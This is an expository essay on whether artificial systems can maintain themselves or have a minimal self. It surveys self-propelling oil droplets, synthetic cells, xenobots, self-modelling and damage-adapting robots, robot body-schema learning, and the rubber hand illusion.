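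A droplet creates the acidity gradient that it moves along, but *From chemotaxis towards soft robots* reports that a gradient imposed from outside can override it and steer the droplet. The droplet resembles Ikegami and Suzuki's simulated cell, which also follows a gradient without a separate sensor or motor. (Ikegami worked on both.)

The droplet carries all its fuel from the start, so it cannot find more by moving, and it stops when the fuel runs out. In 2009 Toyota, Hanczyc and others instead put the fuel in the water and a catalyst in the droplet. *Towards an enactive origin of life* (Virgo, 2016) reproduces their account as an example of lifelike behaviour in simple chemistry. Most of the floating droplets, which were 10 to 140 micrometres across, began to move at 3 to 40 micrometres per second. Waste oil collected at the rear and came off in small drops. Team member Tadashi Sugawara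 told Chemistry World, in *Researchers have developed a new kind of self-propelling oil droplet*, that such a droplet could keep moving as long as someone added fuel. In the experiment, though, a droplet also stopped when waste covered its whole surface.

The 2009 droplets did not change size as they moved, and those that stuck to the glass stayed still without falling apart. So although their movement depended on their chemistry, they did not need to move to persist. In this respect they are more like a robot with a flat battery than a starving bacterium.

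Selection could in principle improve dividing droplets if they passed on useful differences. In Scientific American's *Oil droplets mimic early life*, the biologist Philipp Holliger objects that the droplets lack "software", meaning a molecule like RNA that carries information. Hanczyc replies that the chemistry itself holds the necessary information and that daughter droplets would inherit it. He concedes that traits inherited this way would depend on the environment and could easily be lost.

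### Synthetic cells with genes

Synthetic biologists avoid the inheritance problem by putting DNA into vesicles, along with purified molecules that read it. In *A synthetic cell with integrated DNA self-replication and lipid biosynthesis*, Restrepo Sierra, Ramirez Gomez and colleagues (2026) used six genes, two for copying the DNA and four for making a membrane lipid from ingredients the team supplied. Over 16 hours at 34°C, the DNA increased about tenfold, but the new lipid made up only about 0.7 per cent of the total, too little for the vesicles to grow detectably.

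About 8 per cent of some 34,000 vesicles both copied DNA and made lipid. Another 31 per cent copied DNA without making a detectable amount of lipid, and 10 per cent made lipid without detectably copying DNA. Neither activity was noticeably weaker when the other was present, which the team took as evidence that the two are compatible. This helps engineers who want to add more functions, but it also means that the two processes did not yet depend on each other, as they would have to for operational closure.

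SpudCell, which Kate Adamala, Aaron Engelhart and their teams announced in July 2026, has more of the required dependence. The University of Minnesota's *World’s first synthetic cell with a complete life cycle* (2026) describes it as able to feed, grow, copy its genome and divide. Its DNA is spread over seven rings and codes for a membrane protein that binds to smaller "feeder" vesicles. When a feeder fuses with the cell, it delivers lipids, enzymes and ribosomes, the molecular machines that make proteins. The ribosomes then make more of the binding protein, which lets the cell take in more feeders. EcoBot-III's collecting and digesting formed a similar loop, but SpudCell also makes the part that does the collecting.

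Calles's *SpudCell, what is that?* gives the fullest account of what the cell cannot do. The cell has no metabolism for making small molecules. It cannot make ribosomes, or the protein that accounts for about half the protein mass in its gene-reading machinery. It can divide when proteins crowd together on its membrane and bend it until a daughter cell comes off, but the researchers have to add two of the ingredients. In most of the evolution experiments, they instead divided the cells by forcing them through a filter. They fed the cells, waited 12 hours, divided them and repeated this up to five times.

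By the fifth round the cells were, in Engelhart's words, "limping along a little bit". Scientific American's *Did scientists just create synthetic life?* suggests that the ribosomes may have become too dilute, or that too many cells may have lost some of their genes. Nothing sorts the seven rings of DNA between the daughter cells, so only about 30 per cent of the cells still had all seven after five generations. Adamala told Science News, in *No, SpudCells aren’t alive*, that the cells are "obviously not living".

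Calles concludes that SpudCell grows but does not produce itself. Getting it to make its own ribosomes will be hard because each ribosome has more than 50 proteins and several pieces of RNA. Nobody has yet made a working one from scratch. Bacteria devote about a third of their ribosomes to making parts for other ribosomes.

SpudCell does not regulate itself much either. The vesicles in *A synthetic metabolic network for physicochemical homeostasis* (2019) held ATP, the molecule that cells use to carry energy, at a constant level while the demand for it varied. This was a real correction, unlike the balance in Luisi's vesicles. But the researchers assembled the pathway that did this inside ready-made vesicles, and the pathway did not make its own enzymes or membrane.

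### Machines made of frog cells

Other engineers start with living cells, which already maintain themselves. Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2020), in *A scalable pipeline for designing reconfigurable organisms*, built small machines from the cells of frog embryos. People soon called them xenobots, after the African clawed frog, *Xenopus laevis*.

A computer chose the xenobots' shapes by artificial evolution. It assembled simulated bodies at random from two kinds of block, one passive like skin and one that contracted like heart muscle, and selected the bodies that travelled farthest. After 100 separate runs, the team kept designs that still moved when the timing of the contractions varied. Blackiston then shaped clumps of living skin and heart cells to match, using fine forceps and a tiny electrode. The xenobots were less than a millimetre across and crawled along the bottom of a dish.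 When the team turned one on its back, it could no longer travel, which suggests that the designed shape mattered.

A xenobot cut almost in half closed the wound and kept going. A later version swam using cilia, the small beating hairs that frog skin normally grows, and could close most of a deep cut within about five minutes. Nobody designed this ability to heal, which comes with the cells.

In *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms* (2021), Kriegman and colleagues put a dozen ball-shaped xenobots into a dish with about 60,000 loose frog cells. As the xenobots swam, they pushed the loose cells into piles. The cells stuck together, and after five days the larger piles had become swimming balls that could gather cells themselves. The process usually stopped after one generation and never went beyond two. A computer search then found a C-shaped parent that extended it to as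 many as four generations. The experimenters supplied fresh loose cells for each generation.

Like the Truss Links, xenobots make new machines out of finished parts. Unlike a Truss Link, a frog cell maintains itself, and it dies if its metabolism stops. Xenobots have no mouth or gut and live for roughly ten days on the yolk inside their cells.

It is less clear that a xenobot as a whole maintains itself. Each cell carries its own yolk, so swimming brings it no food, and the xenobot would live about as long if it drifted. The loose cells in the dish also survive for some time on their own. The computer selected the first xenobots for distance travelled, which has little to do with keeping them alive, just as light had little to do with sustaining the neurons of Di Paolo's robot. Most of the precarious autonomy therefore belongs to the cells.

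In some biohybrid machines, which combine living tissue with manufactured parts, the tissue's own activity keeps it active. Lee and colleagues built an artificial fish in 2022 with a layer of human heart muscle cells on each side of its body. When one side contracts, it stretches the other, which makes that side contract. The fish swam for 108 days, and its muscles became stronger during the first month. But the cells lived on nutrients in the surrounding liquid, which the fish did nothing to obtain.

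### Borrowed autonomy

Chemists understand a droplet almost completely because they chose every ingredient, but it can do little about a threat to its existence. The frog cells in a xenobot can repair themselves and adjust to changing conditions, but these abilities come from evolution rather than from engineering. Researchers can therefore use xenobots to learn what living cells do in a new arrangement, but not how something comes to have needs of its own, because the cells had needs before anyone rearranged them.

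This matters less for whether a xenobot has anything at stake, since frog cells die if they starve, whether in a dish or in a pond. It matters a great deal for Froese and Ziemke's programme, in which engineers are meant to create the conditions for an autonomous system to form.

SpudCell may offer a way out of the dilemma. Its ribosomes come from the bacterium *E. coli* and some of its genes from viruses and other bacteria, but none of these parts is alive on its own. If a later version did maintain itself, its autonomy would come from the way its parts worked together. The researchers could then remove the parts one at a time to find out which were necessary, which is almost the same as Di Paolo and Thompson's procedure for detecting closure.

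A cell that made all its own parts would still need a way to detect trouble and respond. Barandiaran and Moreno doubt that such a regulator could arise without natural selection, and SpudCell shows only the beginnings of selection. The researchers gave some cells a stronger genetic switch for the feeding protein, and after five generations these cells made up about 60 per cent of the population, or 70 per cent when feeders were scarce. But the researchers designed this variation themselves, and the cells cannot yet evolve new traits on their own. As Adamala explains in Quanta Magazine's *For the First Time, a Cell Built From Scratch Grows and Divides*, the enzyme that copies the DNA is too accurate to produce useful mutations.

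## Does a robot with a model of its own body maintain itself?

Some robots can detect a change in their bodies and adjust to it, although they make none of their own parts. They use a self-model, a description of the robot's body in its software, to simulate movements before making them. Engineers usually write this description by hand, and it becomes wrong as soon as a leg breaks. In 2006, Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson at Cornell University presented a four-legged robot that worked out its own self-model and revised it after damage.

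### Fifteen guesses about a body

The robot had eight motorised joints and two sensors that measured how far its main body tilted. Its program assumed that the body had eight limb segments lying in one plane, but did not specify how they were joined. They might have formed a single chain, for example, or branched like a tree. The program had to find the arrangement from how the robot tilted when it moved.

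The robot began with a random movement. The program then generated 15 candidate bodies in simulation, altered them at random and kept the changes that helped, until they tilted much as the real robot had. Very different bodies can tilt alike in a single movement, so the program next searched for a movement that would make the candidates' tilts differ most. Suppose two candidates differ only in the length of the right leg. They would tilt alike in a movement that keeps that leg off the ground, but standing on it would tilt one more than the other. The robot carried out the chosen movement, the program revised the candidates to fit all the measurements so far, and the cycle repeated. After 16 movements, the program took the best candidate, searched for a gait that worked for it in simulation, and sent the commands to the real legs.

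Bongard and colleagues compared this method with two that chose movements at random. One made all 16 movements before building any models, and the other revised its models after each movement. All three used about the same amount of computing, and the team ran each 30 times. They then removed the lower part of one leg and ran each method 30 more times to see how accurately it estimated the length of the remaining part, which was 9.7 centimetres.

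| How the program chose movements | Runs with the correct body plan | Average error in the length of the damaged leg |
|---|---|---|
| At random, with all modelling at the end | 7 of 30 | 5.6 cm |
| At random, with modelling after each movement | 8 of 30 | 4.6 cm |
| By disagreement among the candidates | 13 of 30 | 2.2 cm |

With so few runs, the difference between 13 correct body plans and 8 could be chance, but the difference in the leg estimates is too large for that. Even the best method got the body plan wrong more often than right. The damage test was also easier, because the program kept the old body plan and changed only the limb sizes. It could detect a shortened leg, but not a leg reattached in another place.

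The robot could not directly check a model against its actual body, but the more the 15 candidate models agreed, the more accurate they tended to be. Bongard and colleagues therefore took the best model from the run with the most agreement and used it to plan 30 gaits. Unlike random commands, these gaits generally moved the real robot forward, though the distances differed somewhat from the model's predictions. After the damage, the robot found a different gait and kept moving.

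Earlier robots had recovered by physical trial and error, which took far more movements. Bongard told Scientific American that a planetary rover could not risk this, because it might damage itself further or fall off a cliff.

### Recovering without a diagnosis

According to *Fast Damage Recovery in Robotics with the T-Resilience Algorithm* (2013), the 2006 method infers the damage when the model and the observations don't match, then learns a new behaviour from the corrected model. Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, left out the diagnosis. Their six-legged robot carried a map of about 13,000 gaits, compiled in advance by simulating millions of behaviours on an undamaged body. The map sorted the gaits by the share of time each leg spent on the ground and held the fastest gait found for each combination.

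When the robot's speed dropped, it tried the most promising gait on the map, measured its speed with a depth camera, and updated the predictions for that gait and similar ones. If a gait that relied on the left middle leg failed, the predictions for similar gaits fell too. The program sometimes chose a gait because it looked fast and sometimes because its speed was uncertain. It stopped when it found a gait that reached 90 per cent of the best speed still predicted for any gait on the map.

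The team tested the robot with four kinds of damage: one leg shortened, one leg unpowered, one leg missing, and two legs missing. The robot took a median of 66 seconds and eight trials to find a working gait. With that gait, its median speed was between 0.17 and 0.24 metres per second, depending on the damage. The intact robot reached 0.32 metres per second, and the damaged robot reached 0.05 or less with a standard hand-designed gait. A robotic arm with stuck or misaligned joints usually recovered in under 30 seconds.

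Like Ashby's homeostat, the robot responds to failure by trying something else, without representing what went wrong. But the homeostat tries random settings one at a time, whereas the robot can use one test to lower its estimates of many gaits. To do this it needs the map, which depends on a model of the intact body that someone has to supply or the robot has to learn beforehand. The method also produces only a gait, while a corrected self-model could help with other tasks, such as climbing a step.

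### Bodies learned from cameras

Lipson later moved to Columbia University, where his group replaced the candidate bodies of 2006 with neural networks. Evarts (2019), in *A Step Closer to Self-Aware Machines*, describes how Lipson and Robert Kwiatkowski let an arm with four joints move at random and recorded about 1,000 trajectories of 100 points each. After less than 35 hours of training, the network's model matched the real arm to within about 4 centimetres. Using the model alone, the arm picked up an object and put it in a container in 44 per cent of attempts. When it could correct its position at each step, it always succeeded. Kwiatkowski and Lipson then replaced one part with a deformed one. The robot detected the change, retrained its model and did the task almost as well as before.

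A model that predicts only where the gripper will go is of little use in a crowded space, where the elbow may hit something. Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2021), in *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies*, therefore trained a network to predict the space that the whole arm fills. For a point *x* and a set of joint angles *a*, the network estimates

*F*(*x*, *a*)

the distance from the point to the robot's surface, which is zero on the surface and negative inside the body. To touch a ball, the program looks for angles that bring *F* close to zero at points on the ball. To avoid an obstacle, it rejects angles that would put points on the obstacle at or inside the robot's surface.

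Five depth cameras recorded the arm in 7,888 poses. At about eight seconds per pose, this would take about 17 hours, although Columbia Engineering's *A Robot Learns to Imagine Itself* (2022) reports about three. The model was accurate to about 1 per cent of the workspace. In simulation, it produced 95 paths that it predicted would avoid an obstacle, and 92 of them did.

The program detects damage by checking whether the model's error has grown much larger. It then searches for the joint angles that would best explain what the cameras record. When Chen and colleagues unplugged a motor, the inferred angle for that joint stayed at about 90 degrees whatever the command, which pointed to a broken motor. When they fixed a plastic stick to the end of the arm, the inferred angles matched the commands, so the arm's shape must have changed. The program could identify only these two kinds of change,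 and only one at a time. The model fitted the altered arm after 50 new observations and about eight minutes of retraining.

Hu, Lin and Lipson (2023), in *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves*, reduced the equipment to one ordinary camera. They recorded 12,000 images of an arm with four joints, keeping 2,000 for testing. Their program predicts which points in space the arm occupies, turns the prediction into a silhouette, and compares it with the one the camera recorded. Since a fixed camera sees the arm from only one side, they gave the model the rule for how the first two joints rotate the arm. Turning the arm in front of the camera then provides the same information as moving the camera around it. When they fitted a bent link, the predicted silhouette no longer matched the real one, and retraining on new images reduced the difference.

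They measured accuracy only by comparing images. Their model did better than choosing the recorded image with the most similar joint angles, but image comparisons can miss serious errors. In *Analytic Robot Self-Model*, Chen and Tan (2026) gave two models of a simulated arm the same appearance but different joint axes. The models produced almost equally good images, but their average errors in predicting the position of the arm's tip were 34.2 and 2.5 millimetres. The better model's axes came from separate measurements of how the tip moved. On a real arm, the same approach had a median error of 6.4 millimetres.

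Visual self-models face further problems outside the laboratory. In *Robust Visual Embodiment*, Rezvani, Mahmood and Chhabra (2025) found that blur and noise degrade the models and the recovery from damage that depends on them. Cleaning up the images brought performance close to its original level. A robot also cannot carry a ring of cameras, but *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026), a review, describes a legged robot with 12 joints that learned a model of its movement from a single first-person camera.

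### Adapting to damage in about a minute

*Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (Avtges, Ketchum and colleagues, 2026) describes a soft wrist that is much harder to model than a rigid arm. The wrist is built from six plastic lattice tubes, which lengthen or shorten when motors twist them. A camera inside the wrist records how it bends, and a network uses this to estimate the forces acting on it. Cutting or melting a tube changes its stiffness, which makes the estimates wrong.

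Because each tube is a regular lattice, the team could describe damage as a list of cut or melted places, with 54 possibilities per tube. They recorded about six hours of data from intact and damaged tubes and trained the network to predict forces for different kinds of damage. They then chose 30 representative damage states. When new damage occurs, the program leaves the network as it is and estimates a tube's force as

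*a*₁*f*₁ + *a*₂*f*₂ + … + *a*₃₀*f*₃₀

where each *f* is the force that the network predicts for one of the 30 states. The program needs to find only the weights, *a*₁ to *a*₃₀, that best fit the new measurements. For the whole wrist, it used 60 seconds of data and 4.5 seconds of computing.

The team mounted the wrist on a robot arm that had to follow a curved surface by touch. The intact wrist stayed in contact for 85 per cent of the path. After the team burned one tube and cut another, the arm soon lost contact with the surface. Once the program had adapted, the wrist again stayed in contact for an average of 85 per cent of the path over three trials. The wrist served only as a sensor, while the arm did the moving.

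The team decided when to run the program, so it did not have to detect the damage. They also supplied it with the true forces from an external sensor, though they suggest a robot could lift a known weight instead. When they glued cut tubes back together, the repaired tubes were stiffer or softer than before, so the program had to adapt to the repair too.

### Representing a body and producing one

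Avtges and colleagues point out that their method does not distinguish damage from repair. Either one changes the wrist so that the old estimates no longer fit. Similarly, the plastic stick extended the arm's reach but produced a prediction error, just as the broken motor did. A self-model can therefore be accurate or inaccurate without representing whether the body is better or worse off, so having one is not enough for adaptivity in Di Paolo's sense.

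In these robots, the task determines what counts as better. Bongard and colleagues wanted a gait that moved the robot forward, and Cully and colleagues wanted speed.

In Columbia Engineering's *Robots and the Search for Universal Intelligence*, Lipson says that robots need "to learn to take care of themselves" because people cannot keep repairing them. But so far, self-models have restored robots' performance without repairing their bodies. The 2006 robot limped forward on a leg that was still broken. If someone had switched off its modelling program, it would have walked badly, but its legs would have lasted just as long. By Di Paolo and Thompson's test, the model does not enable the body. The body does not enable the model either, since the model would remain in memory, perhaps out of date, even if someone took the legs apart.

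A robot's survival sometimes depends on how well it moves. When one of the six wheels on NASA's Mars rover Spirit stopped turning in 2006, engineers on Earth drove the rover backwards, dragging the wheel. In 2009 Spirit got stuck in sand and could not tilt its solar panels toward the winter sun. It stopped communicating in March 2010, probably because the cold had damaged it. A self-model that helped such a rover keep moving would help preserve its body, much as a limp lets an injured animal keep feeding. But driving did not replace any of Spirit's parts, while an animal that feeds also rebuilds its tissues.

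Lipson sees self-models as a step toward a mind. In 2022 he called self-modelling "a primitive form of self-awareness", but described his robot's version as trivial compared with human self-awareness. Evarts reports his conjecture that human self-awareness may have evolved because being able to imagine oneself was an advantage. In Metzinger's related philosophical theory, the experience of being someone arises from a self-model that the system does not recognise as a model. A network that predicts the outline of an arm is far from what Metzinger describes, but on a theory of this kind it is at least the right sort of starting point.

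Enactivists can reply that representing oneself differs from producing oneself. A robot arm can have a model of itself that is accurate to a few millimetres without producing any of its parts, while a bacterium produces itself without, as far as anyone knows, having a model of its own shape. The robot's model is also a "self-model" largely because engineers connected it to the arm it describes. A network could learn the same model from recordings of another arm of the same design, and someone could then copy it into a thousand more. On the enactivist view, a living body sets itself apart from its surroundings whether or not anything represents it.

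This reply is convincing as an answer to whether self-modelling robots maintain themselves, but less convincing against Lipson's claim that they have a simple kind of self-awareness. Lipson does not claim that they produce themselves, so to refute him, enactivists would also have to show that only something that produces itself can be aware of itself, and their definitions do not establish this.

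The two abilities could be useful together. Lipson's group also built the Truss Links, which a person controlled from a keyboard. A structure made of these links might make some of that person's decisions itself if it had a self-model that covered its shape and the charge in each battery. The model would have to change every time the structure gained or lost a link.

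## How do robots learn which body is theirs?

The robot arms in Lipson's laboratory never had to work out which object in view was their own body, because engineers had aimed the cameras at it. Babies have to learn which body is theirs, and they seem to start before birth. By about 19 weeks of gestation, a fetus opens its mouth before its hand reaches it. Georgie, Schillaci and Hafner report in *An interdisciplinary overview of developmental indices and behavioral measures* (2019) that newborns turn toward a touch on the cheek almost three times as often when it comes from someone else as when it comes from their own hand.

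Researchers in developmental robotics build robots that acquire abilities in stages, as infants do, instead of programming each ability. *Symbol Emergence in Robotics* (2015) quotes a definition of the field as taking direct inspiration from how children's minds develop. Some researchers mainly want more adaptable robots. Others want to test theories about infants, since they can record every internal variable in a robot and try interventions that nobody could try on a baby.

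### Prerequisites and tests

In *Prerequisites for an Artificial Self*, Hafner, Loviken and colleagues (2020) list three things a robot would need before it could develop a minimal self. It must explore its own movements, guided by artificial curiosity, which steers it toward whatever it is currently getting better at. It must build up a body schema, a mostly unconscious representation of its body's shape, posture and reach that it uses to guide movement. It also needs a forward model, which predicts what it will sense as a result of its own motor commands. Each of these already exists in robots, but Hafner and colleagues think the three still have to be integrated.

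They also suggest measuring an artificial self by how well a robot predicts the consequences of its own actions. As a first approximation, better predictions mean a stronger sense of agency and ownership. The "self-manifold" is their name for the region of possible sensations and movements that the robot counts as its own. Prediction errors mark its boundary, which can shift as the body grows or learns new skills. They do not claim that a robot with low prediction error would experience anything.

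Psychologists look for a minimal self in people's behaviour. Georgie and colleagues review studies of how infants touch themselves, how adults perceive the timing and strength of effects they have caused, and how people come to feel that a rubber hand is theirs. Many of the adult studies also ask participants what they felt. Roboticists cannot usefully ask a robot this, but they can read its prediction errors directly. They still need to argue that a small error amounts to any sense of self.

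### Learning from random movement

The simplest way for a robot to learn a body schema is motor babbling, in which it sends random commands to its joints. After each movement, it records its joint angles, which patches of its skin register contact, and where its hand appears in the camera image. Over many movements, the records show regularities. For example, a certain posture always occurs with a touch on the left forearm and the hand in the lower left of the image. A learning algorithm can use these records to build a forward model, which predicts the touch and the image from the posture, and an inverse model, which finds a posture that will produce a desired touch.

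Most random movements, however, touch nothing. In *Active exploration for body model learning through self-touch on a humanoid robot*, Gama, Shcherban and colleagues (2020) gave a simulated Nao, a small humanoid, 1,000 movements in which to learn to touch each sensor on its torso or head with its right hand. Its inverse model was just a list of the postures that had led to a touch. To reach a given spot, the robot used the posture whose recorded touch was nearest. When it moved at random, it hardly ever touched its torso.

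The robot did much better with "goal babbling", in which it chose a spot on its skin, tried the best posture on its list with a little random variation, and recorded the result. A more selective version divided the skin into cells and favoured those with a high interest value,

*I* = |d*C*/d*t*|

where *C* is the distance between the spot the robot aimed for and the spot it touched. A cell loses interest if the robot always hits it, or always misses by the same amount. With a coarse skin on the torso, simple goal babbling let the robot reach about half of the sensors correctly, and the selective version did better.

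The comparison somewhat favours the selective version. It needed a few touches before it could begin choosing goals, so Gama and colleagues first had it babble at random within a narrower range of joint angles until it had made ten touches, which usually took 30 to 50 movements. At that rate, 1,000 random movements within the narrower range would produce at least 200 touches. No robot in the study babbled this way throughout, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from choosing goals.

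Infants may also aim at parts of their bodies from early on. *Learning Body Models* (Hoffmann, 2021) describes experiments in which psychologists attached small buzzers to babies' skin. Babies could reach a buzzer on the chin from about two months, but one on the elbow only at around nine months. Gama and colleagues suggest comparing how well robots and babies reach different parts of the body at each stage. A robot that learned in the same order as babies would be better evidence about infants than one that just learned quickly.

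### A humanoid that touches its own arm

An industrial arm comes with a fixed model of its body (*Body models in humans, animals, and robots*, 2020). Even an undamaged arm differs from this model because of small assembly errors and slight bending. Roncone, Hoffmann and colleagues (2014) had iCub, a humanoid robot, correct its model by touching itself. The robot they used had about 4,200 touch-sensitive points.

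When the iCub touches its left forearm with its right hand, its model predicts the point of contact from the joint angles, and the skin registers where the contact actually occurs. A gap between the two means that some length or angle in the model is wrong. A single touch cannot show which one, because an upper arm that is longer than the model assumes might produce the same gap as a misread elbow. Touches in many postures can separate these possibilities. If *φ* stands for all the adjustable lengths and angles, the program looks for the values that minimise

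*E*(*φ*) = Σₘ |*R*ₘ(*φ*) − *L*ₘ(*φ*)|²

For each touch *m*, *R*ₘ is the contact point calculated through the right arm, and *L*ₘ is the same point calculated through the left. With a correct model and perfect sensors, the two would always coincide.

A robot cannot work out its size from touch alone. If every length in the model were doubled, the two calculated points would still coincide, so the program needs at least one known length. In *Robot self-calibration using multiple kinematic chains*, Stepanova, Pajdla and Hoffmann (2018) used this formula with a simulated iCub and kept several lengths fixed, including that of the touching finger. They found that touch and vision together worked better than either alone. By combining them, the program could estimate 86 lengths and angles at once. The remaining error in the hand's position was about 2 millimetres after 50 poses and 1 millimetre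 after 100. The experimenters had chosen the size of the initial error themselves by distorting the model on purpose.

On real hardware, the error before learning can be much larger. In *Towards Body Schema Learning using Training Data Acquired by Continuous Self-touch*, Li, Haschke and Ritter used two industrial arms, one holding a stick as a finger and the other a touch-sensitive pad as a palm. They first used cameras to estimate how the arms were mounted relative to each other, then estimated it again from touch. The two estimates differed by about 5 millimetres and 1 degree. In an arm a metre long, an error of 1 degree at the base displaces the hand by nearly 2 centimetres. Hand positions predicted from the touch estimate were about ten times as accurate as those predicted from the camera estimate.

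Roncone and colleagues also improved on their iCub's original model. But in all three studies, the robot started with an engineer's model of its body, and the program assumed that both touching surfaces belonged to the robot. The robots therefore learned the exact dimensions of their bodies without having to work out which body was theirs.

Self-touch could in principle let a robot learn which body is its own. When a baby touches her own knee, she feels contact on both the hand and the knee, but when she touches a blanket, she feels it only on the hand. A robot with skin all over could use the same difference to tell its own body from everything else. But the robot would have to do the touching. In one study, the iCub formed a map of its skin from people touching it, and Georgie and colleagues object that the robot should have produced these experiences itself.

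### Objects that are about to touch

Animals also keep track of the space right around the body, called peripersonal space. Some brain cells respond both to touch on a particular patch of skin and to the sight of something approaching that patch. These cells seem to help animals duck or withdraw before a collision.

*Learning Peripersonal Space Representation in a Humanoid Robot with Artificial Skin* (Roncone, 2017) describes an iCub robot that learns to predict whether approaching objects will touch its skin. For each skin sensor, the robot keeps a separate record of how far away approaching objects were, how soon they would arrive, and whether they touched that sensor. Suppose 20 objects have come within 10 centimetres of a sensor, moving fast enough to reach it in half a second, and 15 of them touched it. The robot then estimates a 75 per cent chance that the next object to approach in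 the same way will touch the sensor. A few minutes of experience with objects moving toward a body part is enough for useful predictions. When contact becomes likely, a separate controller moves that body part away.

The robot thus learns from contact with its own skin to respond to a ball flying toward its arm and to ignore one lying on the table, which is a simple kind of relevance. But Hoffmann explains that engineers can reverse the direction of the movement, so that the same predictions make the robot reach for the ball with whichever part is closest. The designers decide whether the robot avoids or seeks touch, just as they can reverse the sign of a reward.

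### The rubber hand

In 1998 the psychologists Matthew Botvinick and Jonathan Cohen showed that people can come to feel that a rubber hand is their own. A participant watches a brush stroke the rubber hand while another brush strokes her hidden real hand in the same place and at the same time. Many people soon seem to feel the brush on the rubber hand and may show fear if someone threatens it. When asked to point to their hidden hand, they tend to point too close to the rubber one. Psychologists call this error proprioceptive drift, after proprioception, the sense of where one's limbs are.

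Hinz, Lanillos and colleagues compared the drift in 20 people with that in a robot arm (*Drifting perceptual patterns suggest prediction errors fusion rather than hypothesis selection*, 2018). The people placed their right hand in a box, with a rubber hand between 15 and 40 centimetres away. Before and after the stroking, they marked on a screen where they felt their index finger was.

| Distance between the hands | Average drift toward the rubber hand | Standard deviation |
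|---|---|---|
| 15 cm | 14.9 mm | 27.1 mm |
| 20 cm | 12.8 mm | 19.0 mm |
| 25 cm | 13.2 mm | 23.5 mm |
| 30 cm | 4.4 mm | 15.5 mm |
| 35 cm | 7.8 mm | 18.0 mm |
| 40 cm | 5.5 mm | 31.3 mm |

The results varied so much between people that none of the six averages is significant after correcting for six tests. But the three shortest distances taken together show a clear drift of about 14 millimetres, while the three longest do not.

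The robot had joint sensors, a camera and skin that could detect a nearby hand. It first learned to predict where its hand would appear in the camera image for any posture. The experimenters then covered the arm and touched a fake one in view while the robot's skin received matching signals. The robot constantly adjusted its estimate of its own posture to reduce its prediction errors. During the first five seconds, before any touch, the estimate settled on the true posture. When the robot began to see and feel touches at the same time, the estimate drifted toward the fake arm.

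A version with only one dimension shows why. Let *p* be the hand's position according to the joints and *v* its position according to the camera, which in this case registers the fake hand. Each source has a precision, *a* for the joints and *b* for the camera, which is higher when the source is less noisy. The estimate that minimises the weighted squared errors is

*x* = (*ap* + *bv*)/(*a* + *b*)

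If the real hand is at 0, the fake one is at 15 centimetres and the joint readings are nine times as precise as the camera's, the estimated hand position is 1.5 centimetres. People's estimates drifted about as far at that distance. In the full model, the fake hand has less influence when it is farther from the expected position or when the touches are not synchronised.

### What the drift measures

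The robot's drift was similar in size to the people's at short distances and, like theirs, disappeared at long ones. But Hinz and colleagues had used the human data to tune how the fake hand's influence falls with distance in the model, so part of the agreement came from this tuning. A better test would be the model's prediction of a much larger drift at 10 centimetres, which they could not try on people because their box did not allow distances below 15. They also had to adjust the robot's senses by adding noise to the joint readings. As Butz, Hafner and Lanillos (2026) note in *Building a robotic self*, people see their hands more precisely than they feel them, whereas a robot's joint sensors are usually more precise than its camera.

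They argue that the brain merges the two positions. On a rival account, the brain judges whether the seen and felt strokes have a common cause, and accepts the rubber hand if this is probable enough. The human averages can't show which account is right, because a small shift in everyone and a large shift in a few people could produce the same average. If the positions merge, people should also place the rubber hand too close to the real one. Hinz and colleagues found this only at 30 centimetres, where the drift in the real hand's perceived position was not significant.

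Even a perfect match between the robot's drift and people's would reveal little about ownership. People whose estimates of their hand's position drifted further did not report a stronger illusion, and reports of the illusion were about as strong at distances where the drift had vanished. Asked whether they felt as if the rubber hand were their own, participants averaged about −5 on a scale from −100 to 100. Hinz and colleagues accept that drift and felt ownership are probably different processes, and that their model may explain only the first. The experiment shows that reducing prediction errors is enough to produce a drift, but not that the robot, or even a person who shows the drift, feels that the hand is their own.

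In their account of a robot's minimal self, Butz and colleagues ask whether the robot can tell which body is its own and which events it has caused, leaving aside conscious experience. They suggest that the feeling of ownership may depend on a second process, which monitors how well the evidence agrees and how uncertain it is. They also think that a robot needs to infer which parts of its situation matter at a given moment, which they call the hardest problem and leave for future work.

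Other researchers have given the task to large pretrained models. *Sensorimotor Self-Recognition in Multimodal Large Language Model-Driven Robots* (2025) evaluates robots run by language models that also process sensor data. It measures four dimensions of a minimal self, including awareness of the surroundings and self-identification, with memory linking past and present. Such a model may need less experience of its body than a babbling robot does, because its training data already includes a lot of text about robots. For the same reason, a correct answer about what kind of body it has is weaker evidence that it learned this by moving.

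### A body the robot could do without

Butz and colleagues propose a test of whether an agent can identify its own arm and protect it. The agent sees three arms on a screen, two of them fake, and a hammer appears above one. The agent can raise a finger to find out which arm is its own, and should then pull that arm away only if the hammer is above it.

Enactivists could accept that a robot that passed this test knew which arm was its own, but they would doubt that it had any reason of its own to save the arm. If the hammer smashed the arm, the robot's predictions would be wrong only until it relearned its body, as the robots with self-models did after damage. Its prediction error could then be as low as before, and its sense of self just as strong by Hafner and colleagues' rough measure. Enactivists would regard a body that a system can lose in this way as just another object it has learned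 to predict.

The rubber hand illusion also poses a difficulty for enactivists, because it shows that people can feel they own something that does nothing to keep them alive. Georgie and colleagues describe an experiment in which people felt some ownership of a virtual balloon whose size changed with their movements. So the feeling of ownership follows the match between movement and sensation, as the roboticists say. Enactivists can reply that only a living body can have such an illusion. This may be true, but the experiments do not test it, because all their participants were living people.

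## Can a robot tell its own actions and reflection from another's?

In the rubber hand experiment, participants keep still, so they may feel that the hand is theirs without feeling that they are moving it. Psychologists often explain agency, the sense of causing a movement, with the comparator account. *Modelling sensory attenuation as Bayesian causal inference across two datasets* (2025) traces this account to engineers' theories of motor control. When the brain sends a command to the muscles, a forward model predicts what the movement will look and feel like. The brain then compares the prediction with what the senses register. A small mismatch marks the event as self-caused, and a large one suggests that something else caused it.

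### Two arms in view

Suppose a robot sees two arms, one of them its own. It commands its arm to move left, and its forward model predicts that the arm will shift 80 pixels left in the camera image. Arm A shifts 77 pixels left and arm B shifts 50, so the prediction is off by 3 pixels for A and 30 for B. If the robot's predictions about its own arm are usually right to within 10 pixels, A is probably its own.

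A stranger's arm could match the robot's movement once by chance, so the robot should repeat the test at irregular times. If the arm has a one-in-five chance of matching any one movement, it has about a 1 in 3,000 chance of matching five in a row. A person who deliberately copies the robot will match far more often, but usually a moment late.

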